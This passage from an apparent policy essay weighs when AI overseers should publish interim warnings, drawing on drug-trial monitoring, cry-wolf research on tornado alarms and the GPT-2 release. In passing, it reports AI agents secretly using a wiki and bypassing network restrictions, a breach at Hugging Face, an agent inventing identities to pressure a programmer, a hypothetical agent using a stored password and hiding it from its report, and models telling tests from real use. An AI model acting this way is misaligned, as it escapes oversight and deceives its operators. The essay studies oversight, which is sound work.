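OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised to publish a framework.

OpenAI did not say when it had learned about the wiki. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for weeks. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that this followed visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI had another warning sign almost three weeks before its agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face.

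Lawmakers reacted harshly. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the July breach he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had told Europe while stonewalling Congress.

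These reactions are weak evidence of a loss of trust. Casar and Bores had already been campaigning for stricter rules, and nobody measured what customers or the public thought before and after. OpenAI's response may be stronger evidence, because it had an incentive to play the episode down but conceded within a day that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

The premise also applies less well to overseers than to developers. A company that keeps quiet about its own product's failures looks self-interested, but an evaluator that waits for better data has a respectable reason. The evaluator's silence may also never be discovered. The wiki posts were on public websites, which is why Willison could not understand why OpenAI would try to hide them. Transcripts on an evaluator's private server are much harder for outsiders to find.

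However, evaluators have their own interests. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on developers for access and want to stay on good terms with them. If an evaluator withheld a concern that later proved correct, people would suspect it of protecting that access, even if it had only wanted a larger sample. It can guard against this by recording at the time what it knew and why it waited, then publishing that record once the investigation ends. The record would not help anyone during the wait, so this conflict of interest is a better argument for keeping honest records than for warning immediately.

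### 5. For some AI risks, conclusive evidence may come only with the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that do nothing or cause harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations and so does not resolve the dilemma.

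The problem is less severe for scams that use AI-generated voices or text, because they harm many people separately and evidence can build up from case to case. It is worse for dangers that may arise only with more capable systems, where researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory experiments. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave after it, and Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at telling tests from real use. So an overseer could test for a year without getting a decisive answer.

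#### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Several prominent people have argued that evidence should come before AI regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. It warned that legislators who do not understand a risk clearly may do more harm than good.

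Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure. And a run of successes can create false confidence, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986.

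Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation long after there was good reason to act. They see a similar danger in AI, and they criticise *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to industry. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the paper's argument is wrong.

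Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register powerful models, report serious incidents or commission independent risk assessments. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence at a modest cost. They list 15 such measures.

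The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. One calls for strong evidence for highly committal policies, and the other mostly defends measures that commit governments to fairly little. An interim warning bans nothing, and the overseer can correct it later, so someone who wants strong evidence before regulation can consistently support early warnings. The disagreement returns if a warning works like a ban in practice, for instance because customers abandon a product or a government blocks its release the same week. Neither paper shows how often this happens.

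#### Can the premise justify any alarm?

If an overseer need not wait for conclusive evidence, it may seem that it could warn about anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that probability estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because people have no past data with which to calibrate them.

The premise concerns what an overseer can expect to gain by waiting, not how likely the danger is. If another month of tests would probably settle whether a model steals passwords, the overseer may have good reason to run them before warning anyone. But if no feasible test would settle the matter, waiting for proof means never warning. In either case, the warning needs to rest on something the overseer has observed, such as a transcript or a failed safeguard.

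The events of 2026 suggest that the premise covers fewer cases than its supporters might think. The breach of Hugging Face was serious but limited, and it produced a great deal of evidence about how groups of agents behave. If smaller accidents usually come before larger ones, overseers will often get strong evidence before the worst happens. Krueger doubts that anyone can count on this, because the AI involved in the next accident will be more capable. He told Nolan that people around San Francisco were asking whether the breach had been "the last warning shot".

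### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

The content of a warning matters as much as its timing. Cotra, the METR researcher who doubts that AI safety is ready for auditors, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would then need to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra gives three reasons. Competing developers find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, so public documents are the main way they learn from one another. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company.

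Her essay is about investigations in general, but its argument applies especially to unfinished ones. An overseer that has not reached a verdict can still have evidence worth publishing. If it announces only that a model "may be dangerous", readers can only believe it or not. If it publishes the number of runs, the test conditions and the relevant transcripts, a reader who thinks the test was unrealistic can say exactly why, and another laboratory can repeat it. The Nightingale group published such details, and Wiedermann-Möller could extend its findings the same day because he had the data. OpenAI's first notices about Astra gave outsiders nothing comparable.

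Partial evidence can mislead because, early in an investigation, an overseer is likely to have a few alarming transcripts and no clear idea of how typical they are. If it publishes four runs in which an agent stole a password, it should also publish the 196 in which the agent did not, or at least say how many there were.

Full publication is also rarely possible. Cotra acknowledges that companies' trade secrets and evaluators' limited time can prevent it. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. The wiki posts that the Nightingale researchers published included working instructions for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, and Willison reprinted one of the posts the same day.

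## The case for waiting

Some people would rather an AI overseer held back a warning until its evidence was firmer. They can argue that early findings tend to be exaggerated, that wrong warnings harm people, that published details help attackers, and that early release can spoil an investigation or end the overseer's access. Each argument is right in some cases, but often it is better to change what the warning contains, for example by leaving out instructions an attacker could use, than to delay it.

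### Early findings exaggerate

If most suspected dangers are not real, even a good test will produce many false alarms. Suppose an overseer investigates 100 suspected dangers, of which 10 are real. Its test catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it flags 8 real dangers and 4.5 false ones. If the overseer issues a warning after every flag, 64% of its warnings are right. If the test catches only 30% of real dangers, it flags 3 real ones and the same 4.5 false ones, and 40% of the warnings are right.

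The general formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let *R* be the ratio of real dangers to unreal ones (here 10/90), *P* the share of real dangers that the test catches, and *α* the share of unreal ones that it wrongly flags:

share of warnings that are right = *PR* / (*PR* + *α*)

Ioannidis extends the formula to two situations that AI overseers could easily face. The first is bias, which can arise when testers choose their definitions after seeing the data and may turn some negative results into positive ones. The second is competition, where several teams study the same question and the public hears from whichever finds something. The table applies his formulas to the same 100 suspected dangers, and the last row adds a second test.

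| Situation | Real dangers flagged | False ones flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test catches 80% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Test catches 30% | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Test catches 80%, but bias turns a tenth of negatives into positives | 8.2 | 13.1 | 39% |
| Five overseers each run the 80% test, and one flag is enough | 10 | 20.4 | 33% |
| Two independent 80% tests must both flag the danger | 6.4 | 0.2 | 97% |

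In 2005 Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where researchers were still experimenting with their methods and reported only the "best" results. Cotra's complaint that AI safety has no settled methods suggests the problem remains.

The last row gives the best argument for a short wait. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept Ioannidis's reasoning but show that a positive finding is much more likely to be true when a repeat study confirms it. In this example the second test removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses 1.6 of the 8 real dangers that the first test caught. The second test helps only if it is independent of the first, because a tester who reruns a flawed set-up will probably get the same wrong answer twice.

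The arithmetic also treats every flag alike. In a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that his model greatly understates how much a good study can prove. An overseer with logs of an agent submitting malicious code to a real project has much stronger evidence than one with a borderline test score. The percentages in the table hardly apply to whether that event happened. They are more relevant to claims about how often it happens, what causes it and whether it happens outside tests.

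### Striking results overstate the size of a danger

A real danger can also look bigger than it is. Suppose an agent steals passwords in 1% of runs, and many testers each run it 200 times. Each will see two thefts on average, but some will see more by chance. If testers publish only when they see at least four, about one in seven will publish, and their average estimate will be 2.3%, more than double the true rate. This happens without any mistakes or lies, because the testers who saw fewer thefts didn't publish.

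A stricter standard makes this worse. If testers publish only after six thefts, the average published estimate rises to 3.2%. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that, for estimates with normally distributed errors, the exaggeration grows as the threshold for publication rises and shrinks as the study becomes better able to detect the effect. An overseer therefore reduces the exaggeration by waiting for a larger sample, but increases it by keeping the sample small and waiting for a more shocking result.

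Very weak studies can be badly wrong. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with only a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. The statistically significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them showed an effect in the wrong direction.

Van Zwet and Cator propose shrinking the estimate. In their simplest model, the researcher multiplies the observed effect by *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²), where *τ* measures how much true effects usually vary around zero and *s* measures the noise in this study. If the two are equal, the researcher halves the estimate. AI overseers would have difficulty applying this method because nobody knows *τ* for a kind of behaviour that has only just appeared. A simpler remedy is to publish the results of every test, including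 the uneventful ones, so that readers do not see only the lucky or unlucky extremes.

### The LIGHT trial

The obesity drug Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion made by Orexigen, shows how far early data can mislead. Contrave slightly raised patients' blood pressure and heart rate, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required the LIGHT trial to check whether it caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from cardiovascular disease. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 8,910 patients to Contrave or a placebo and planned to continue until 378 such events had occurred.

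The FDA was willing to approve Contrave after about a quarter of the trial's events if the data ruled out a doubling of risk. Only a small team at Orexigen was to see those data. The full trial would then test whether the drug raised the risk by 40% or more.

The main result was the hazard ratio, roughly the rate of events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those on placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug.

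| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| 64%, when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. According to the medical journal NEJM (2015), Orexigen had by then shared the 25% results with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, and the FDA said it would need a new trial to settle the 40% question. In March 2015, an Orexigen patent that claimed a way of reducing cardiovascular risk disclosed the ratio of 0.59. The company's shares rose 32% that day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*.

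The apparent benefit was already disappearing. According to a Cleveland Clinic statement reproduced in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015), 55 of the events in the second quarter of the trial's events occurred in patients on Contrave and 43 in patients on placebo. On 12 May the trial's steering committee published the results from the first 50% of events to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart. It also recommended ending the trial, and both companies then behind the drug agreed.

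Steven Nissen, who led LIGHT, said in TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* that the committee had no choice. Patients could leave to take a drug that was already on sale, and doctors would hesitate to give anyone a placebo after hearing of a 41% reduction in risk. Fierce Pharma's *Orexigen puts Contrave at risk by stopping yet another heart study* reports that Orexigen later stopped enrolling patients in the replacement trial too. Europe's drug regulator still considers the drug's heart safety uncertain beyond 12 months of use. EMA's *Mysimba*, which uses the European brand name, gives 2028 as the expected date for results from another trial.

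The early data were less misleading than the headline. The 95% interval around 0.59 ran from 0.39 to 0.90, so it included the later estimate of 0.88, and 0.95 was just outside it. Among patients who were taking their pills, the gap was only 30 events to 23. The 25% analysis was also correct on the FDA's first question, since later data confirmed that Contrave did not double the risk. In an editorial that TCTMD describes, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty argued that the researchers could have published the 50% results and continued the trial despite the leak.

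### Why trial committees keep interim results confidential

Large drug trials usually have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that includes doctors and at least one statistician and reviews results as they come in. In guidance from 2006, the FDA advised that almost nobody else should see comparisons between the treatment groups before the trial ends. An investigator who knows which treatment is doing better may recruit different patients or monitor them differently. A company that knows the interim results may be unable to change the trial's design without biasing it.

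Committees also set strict limits for stopping early, because each extra look at the data is another chance to get a striking result by luck. If researchers test a useless drug at the usual 5% level five times, evenly spaced through a trial, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive. LIGHT's halfway analysis therefore used a 99.7% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%. By that standard, the interval around the leaked 0.59 would have run from about 0.31 to 1.11, a range that includes 1, which means no effect.

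Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit even when the stopping limit is strict. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with a common stopping limit. In the typical trial that stopped early, the true benefit was about two-thirds of the observed one, but the drug was harmful in fewer than 1% of those trials. Early results that pass a demanding test are more likely to be wrong about the size of an effect than about its direction.

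AI overseers cannot simply copy the rule of confidentiality. LIGHT's leak was a claim of benefit by a company that profited from it, whereas an interim warning is a claim of harm. The FDA advises that it is "usually appropriate to demand less rigorous proof of harm" than of benefit when deciding whether to stop a trial. It makes an exception when a treatment also seems to work, because doctors then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh against the benefit. That exception may well apply to a useful AI model, but it is more relevant to deciding what to do about the model than to deciding whether to disclose the danger.

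The kind of evidence may differ too. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so researchers can link them to a drug only by comparing groups. But the FDA's draft revised guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), notes that one case can be enough to link a drug to some reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin disease. An AI agent inventing identities to pressure a programmer is more like the skin disease, because this behavior has no ordinary background rate.

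Above all, secrecy in a drug trial comes with safeguards for patients. The committee sees all the results, watches for harm and can recommend that the trial stop. A trial also has a planned end, after which the researchers can publish. But the UK institute cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, and many AI investigations have no fixed end. If an overseer keeps its findings secret without these safeguards, users are less protected than patients in a trial.

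### Wrong warnings harm people

A false alarm can damage the overseer's credibility, and it can also harm users, the developer and people affected by the resulting policies.

Users may give up something useful, as patients have done after drug warnings. A hospital that switches off an AI system for reading scans has to return to its old method, which may be slower or less accurate. How much it loses depends partly on what the overseer recommends. Checking the system's logs might take an afternoon, while replacing the system could take months. An overseer with weak evidence can recommend checking the logs and explain what further finding would justify replacing the system. Some users will drop the product anyway, and the overseer should count that as a downside of warning.

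A wrongly named developer can lose customers and investors within hours. Orexigen's shares rose 32% on one misleading figure, and a false alarm could cause a similar fall. The risk is also greatest for developers that cooperate. With the test described earlier, a developer that lets an overseer investigate 100 suspected dangers can expect four or five false flags, while one that refuses access gets none. If every flag became a public warning, developers would have good reason to refuse. The overseer can reduce the unfairness by publishing how many tests it ran. It can also describe the behaviour first and name the developer only after confirming whose model was responsible. Until then, however, users cannot tell whether they are exposed, and people may suspect every developer.

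Policy is harder to reverse, because a law can stay in force long after an overseer has withdrawn the claim behind it. Policymakers can also go wrong when the danger is real but the early explanation for it is wrong. After the UK institute's August notice, a government might reasonably have required testers to tell agents which people are real. That rule would probably have done little, since Mythos 5 attacked regardless of such information in the October replays. Overseers can help by separating what happened from why they think it happened. Governments can start with measures that expire or that produce evidence, such as the incident reporting that Casper and colleagues favour.

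### Published details can help attackers

Secrecy protects people only if an attacker needs what the overseer knows. When an agent misbehaves without anyone asking it to, as in the UK institute's tests, withholding the finding may mainly keep it from people who could watch for the behaviour. The case for secrecy is stronger when the overseer has found a way to make a model do something harmful, or a flaw that a model can exploit.

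Even then, the overseer can often state the danger without the method. In the password example, it could publish this notice:

> In 4 of 200 test runs, an AI agent used a stored password without permission and left this out of its report. We do not know how often this happens in real offices. Businesses whose agents can reach stored passwords should move the passwords and check their access logs. We will publish an update within 30 days.

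A business could act on this the same day. Someone trying to copy what the agent did would still not know how the task was worded, where the agent found the password or how it got past any restrictions. In a real case, OpenAI said in September that Astra had broken through the defences of a hardened browser. The statement was useful to people who defend browsers, but it would not alone enable anyone to repeat the attack.

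AI makes it harder to warn people about a flaw without revealing how to exploit it. An attacker could ask a model to fill in what a vague warning leaves out, much as the Nightingale researchers used Kimi K3 to narrow their search. If a capable model could work out the method from one sentence, and the people at risk cannot protect themselves until the developer fixes the flaw, the overseer should keep the warning private until a fix is available or attackers are already using the flaw.

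Withholding the method also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. The overseer can partly solve this by sharing the details in confidence with another laboratory and publishing whether that laboratory got the same result.

### Early release can spoil the investigation or end access

LIGHT was vulnerable because its patients and doctors could react to the news. An AI model's existing transcripts do not change when a newspaper reports on them, and testers can usually run the model again. But the developer may alter or withdraw the model before anyone finds the cause of the problem. Published test scenarios may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the test. An overseer can guard against much of this by copying the records, asking the developer to preserve that version of the model and keeping some scenarios private, which justifies delaying publication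 by days but not by months.

An overseer that has warned the public also has a reason to find that it was right. Ioannidis lists scientists' commitment to their own findings as a source of bias, and the FDA advises against appointing people with strong views about a treatment to the committee monitoring its trial. Monitoring committees limit this bias by agreeing on their rules before they see the data. An overseer could state in its warning what result would lead it to withdraw the claim. It could also let someone else check its work, as the UK institute is doing by giving METR its transcripts.

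Losing access could do more lasting damage, because an overseer that a developer shuts out over one warning may be unable to find the next danger. The UK institute did not lose access after its August notice, at least in the short term. By October it had tested newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without their cyber classifiers, which probably required the companies' help.

That is a single, unusually favourable case. Both companies had recently disclosed similar incidents themselves, and a developer would find it more awkward to shut out a government institute than a small nonprofit. Nobody outside the overseers knows how many warnings they have held back to protect their access. An overseer that always yields to developers keeps its access, but the public learns little from it. The overseer would do better to agree with the developer on its right to publish before testing starts,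 when neither side knows what the tests will find.

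## Whether false alarms cost overseers their credibility

A false alarm may do its worst damage later, when the overseer issues a correct warning and people ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. If false alarms do have this effect, an overseer that warns on weak evidence makes people less likely to respond when it has a stronger case.

A "response" to a warning can mean trust in the source, belief in the particular warning, or action, and each can occur without the others. A hospital manager may trust the UK institute completely but doubt one of its warnings because the test looked unrealistic. Another manager may distrust the institute but change the hospital's passwords anyway because it only takes ten minutes. Researchers can easily measure trust with a survey, but a warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

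### Threatened shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms, described in the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They were less afraid the second time.

Later experiments let the volunteers protect themselves. Warnings came in three stages over three minutes, and volunteers could act at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective behaviour depended mainly on when volunteers made this decision, so the next experiment used instructions to put them under time pressure.

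These volunteers learned within minutes that an alarm was false, and they knew only what the experimenter told them about the danger. Readers of an overseer's warning can usually consult other sources, and they may wait months or years to learn whether the warning was right.

### Tornadoes, hurricanes and a dam

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Raising the false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

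This is the most worrying result in the literature because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier there, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states and matched the answers to each county's tornado warning record. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of warnings had been false. Respondents estimated 39% on average, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates.

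The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning. A small sample is not a good explanation for this null result. Judging by the margins of error that Lim and colleagues report, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio could plausibly have lowered the odds of taking action by no more than about 4% in one pair of surveys and 8% in the other. A change that small would be unlikely to cause 12% more deaths.

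The surveys have a weakness too, because people may misremember or flatter themselves. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, but 44% said they would be more critical of them. Lim and colleagues still advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are undecided.

Other tornado studies also conflict. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 804 people by Trainor and co-authors, who found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. Yet a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed the ratio to be. If people do not know how often their local warnings are wrong, it is unclear how false alarms could make them less likely to act, so some other feature of those counties may be responsible.

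Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996 and found little sign that an earlier false alarm kept people at home, even though evacuating disrupts a household far more than spending a few minutes in a basement. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reads their work as evidence that residents follow their own tolerance for risk and feel that official orders ignore their circumstances. LeClerc also cites an analysis of field data in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

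The town of Carnation, Washington, is a less comforting case. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that a crew working on the town's dam-failure siren accidentally set it off, and it blared for more than 40 minutes. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody else came. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Nobody knows what the town would do in an actual flood, but residents had good reason to doubt the siren because every alarm had been false.

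### Road salt and lottery-like games

Laboratory experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else fixed. LeClerc had students manage a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised students whether to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing.

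LeClerc analysed 354 students, including a group that received no advice. The table combines students who saw the probability with those who did not. A compliance score of 1 means the advice had no influence.

| Advice to salt began at | Advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezing nights with no advice to salt | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
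| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students' trust in the advice rose as false alarms fell, as the fable predicts, but their compliance rose at first and then collapsed. At the 40% setting they gave the advice their highest trust rating but ignored it, perhaps because it had missed most of the freezing nights. An overseer that measured its credibility only by asking people whether they trusted it would miss this collapse in compliance.

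Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference among students who saw only the advice, but giving students the probability as well did. At the 20% setting, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), also concludes that stating the uncertainty did more good than slightly reducing false alarms.

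*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a similar result in a different game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose whether to pay a fixed price for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50%. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. When protection was worth buying, students who saw the probability bought it 88% of the time, compared with 62% for students who saw only the advice to buy it and 22% for students who saw neither.

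Bolton and Katok found a cry-wolf effect in every format, but it was larger when the advice came without a probability. Each earlier wrong forecast, whether a false alarm or a false reassurance, made students less likely to follow the next advice to depart from the usual choice. Bolton and Katok estimated that it lowered the odds by roughly 5% when students saw the probability and 9% when they did not. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the advice was calculated could replace giving the probability.

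### Why the results disagree

Part of the answer is that people cannot lose faith over errors they never notice. In the games, players saw after every round whether the forecast had been right. But someone who shelters during a tornado warning may never learn whether a tornado touched down nearby, because the warnings cover a wide area.

Forecasters and the public also count false alarms differently. If a tornado arrives at a different place or time than forecast, the warning officially counts as a false alarm, but a frightened resident may see it as a narrow escape. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argue for this reason that the standard statistics misstate the number of real false alarms, and they question the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond. The sirens in Carnation were a false alarm by either count, because the dam was intact.

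The effect of lost trust also depends on how much effort or money a response takes. People who barely trust a warning may still take an easy precaution, so the same loss of trust could have no effect on whether people change their passwords but a large effect on whether a hospital replaces its software.

As in the laboratory, an AI overseer's mistakes are unlikely to go unnoticed, because it issues few public warnings and both journalists and the developer will be watching. But its warnings will be spread out like a weather service's, and nobody will hear 60 of them in an hour. If the modest effect per error in Bolton and Katok's game carried over, one or two false alarms would do an overseer little harm, but a long run of them would do a lot. That it would carry over is a guess, because the students were playing for a few dollars and had no reason to suspect the forecaster's motives.

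### Admitting uncertainty in advance

Overseers may lose little trust by saying "we are not sure." *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

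For the password example, this favours "4 runs in 200, so the true rate in this test is probably between 0.5% and 5%" over "the system may sometimes steal passwords". However, the experiments were about the exact size of quantities that everyone agrees exist, such as the number of migrants. An overseer is often unsure whether the danger exists at all outside its test, and it cannot honestly give a range for that.

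Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied a situation closer to an overseer's in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science*. They ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID-19 projections, while scientists were repeatedly revising their models. Emphasising the uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down raised support at first, but a later reversal of the projection could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. A confident warning can therefore bring an overseer credibility that it may lose if the finding changes, as early findings often do.

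Openness can also raise trust while making people less willing to do what the authorities want. Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the description disclosed unfavourable features, fewer people were willing to take the vaccine, but trust in the health authorities rose. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An institute that published an awkward finding about a popular AI system might likewise gain trust, even from people who kept using it.

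Stating a probability has a drawback when the danger is severe, because people can take a small number as a reason to do nothing. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, students who saw a chance of freezing between about 17% and 23% salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was the better choice. An overseer that puts the chance of a serious danger at 10% should say in the same sentence why 10% is enough to justify the precaution it recommends.

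### GPT-2

People who think AI warnings have already lost credibility often point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version and released a much smaller one because it worried that people could use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

OpenAI's announcement was more tentative than the headlines about an AI that was "too dangerous to release". The company called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

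OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November 2019 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that Cornell University researchers had found that readers rated the full model's text as fairly credible, but only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. Middlebury Institute researchers, it added, had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

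OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was only partly a false alarm. OpenAI was right that the model could produce convincing text, but it was wrong, or at least far too worried, about the harm. Anyone has been able to download the full model since 2019, and it has not become known for any large-scale abuse. The delay in releasing it cannot explain much of that, since it lasted less than nine months.

"False alarm" fairly describes OpenAI's 2019 concern about GPT-2 itself, but not the wider concern about machine-written propaganda. OpenAI's defenders can argue that the warning was about where such models were heading, and OpenAI did write in 2019 about the direction of the technology as well as about one model. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its newer models, although none appeared to have gained a significant audience. But if a warning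 about one system counts as correct whenever a more powerful system causes similar trouble five years later, almost no warning could ever be wrong.

The effect on OpenAI's credibility is harder to judge. In 2019, critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and some commentators made similar accusations about the incident reports of 2026. GPT-2 may have contributed to the later suspicion, but the companies' commercial motives would have made people suspicious anyway.

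No study appears to have measured how a false alarm by an AI overseer affects the response to its next warning. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by showing IT managers an overseer's record containing a false alarm, a miss or neither, followed by a new warning, and observing which managers check their logs. For now, claims that one mistaken warning would ruin an evaluator's credibility, or that it would do no harm, rely on research about tornado warnings, vaccines and games with tokens.

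### Credibility lost by staying silent

An overseer cannot protect its reputation simply by warning less often. A 2015 study by Ripberger and co-authors, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

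Research on cockpit alerts tends to support tolerating false alarms. In an experiment described in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task resembling flight control while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. They complied with the alert less as false alerts increased, but systems prone to misses seemed to hurt performance, and a setting with four false alerts for every miss improved accuracy. The pilots needed the alert to catch every conflict because they were busy with the other task. Customers of AI companies depend on warnings in much the same way, since few of them can test a model themselves.

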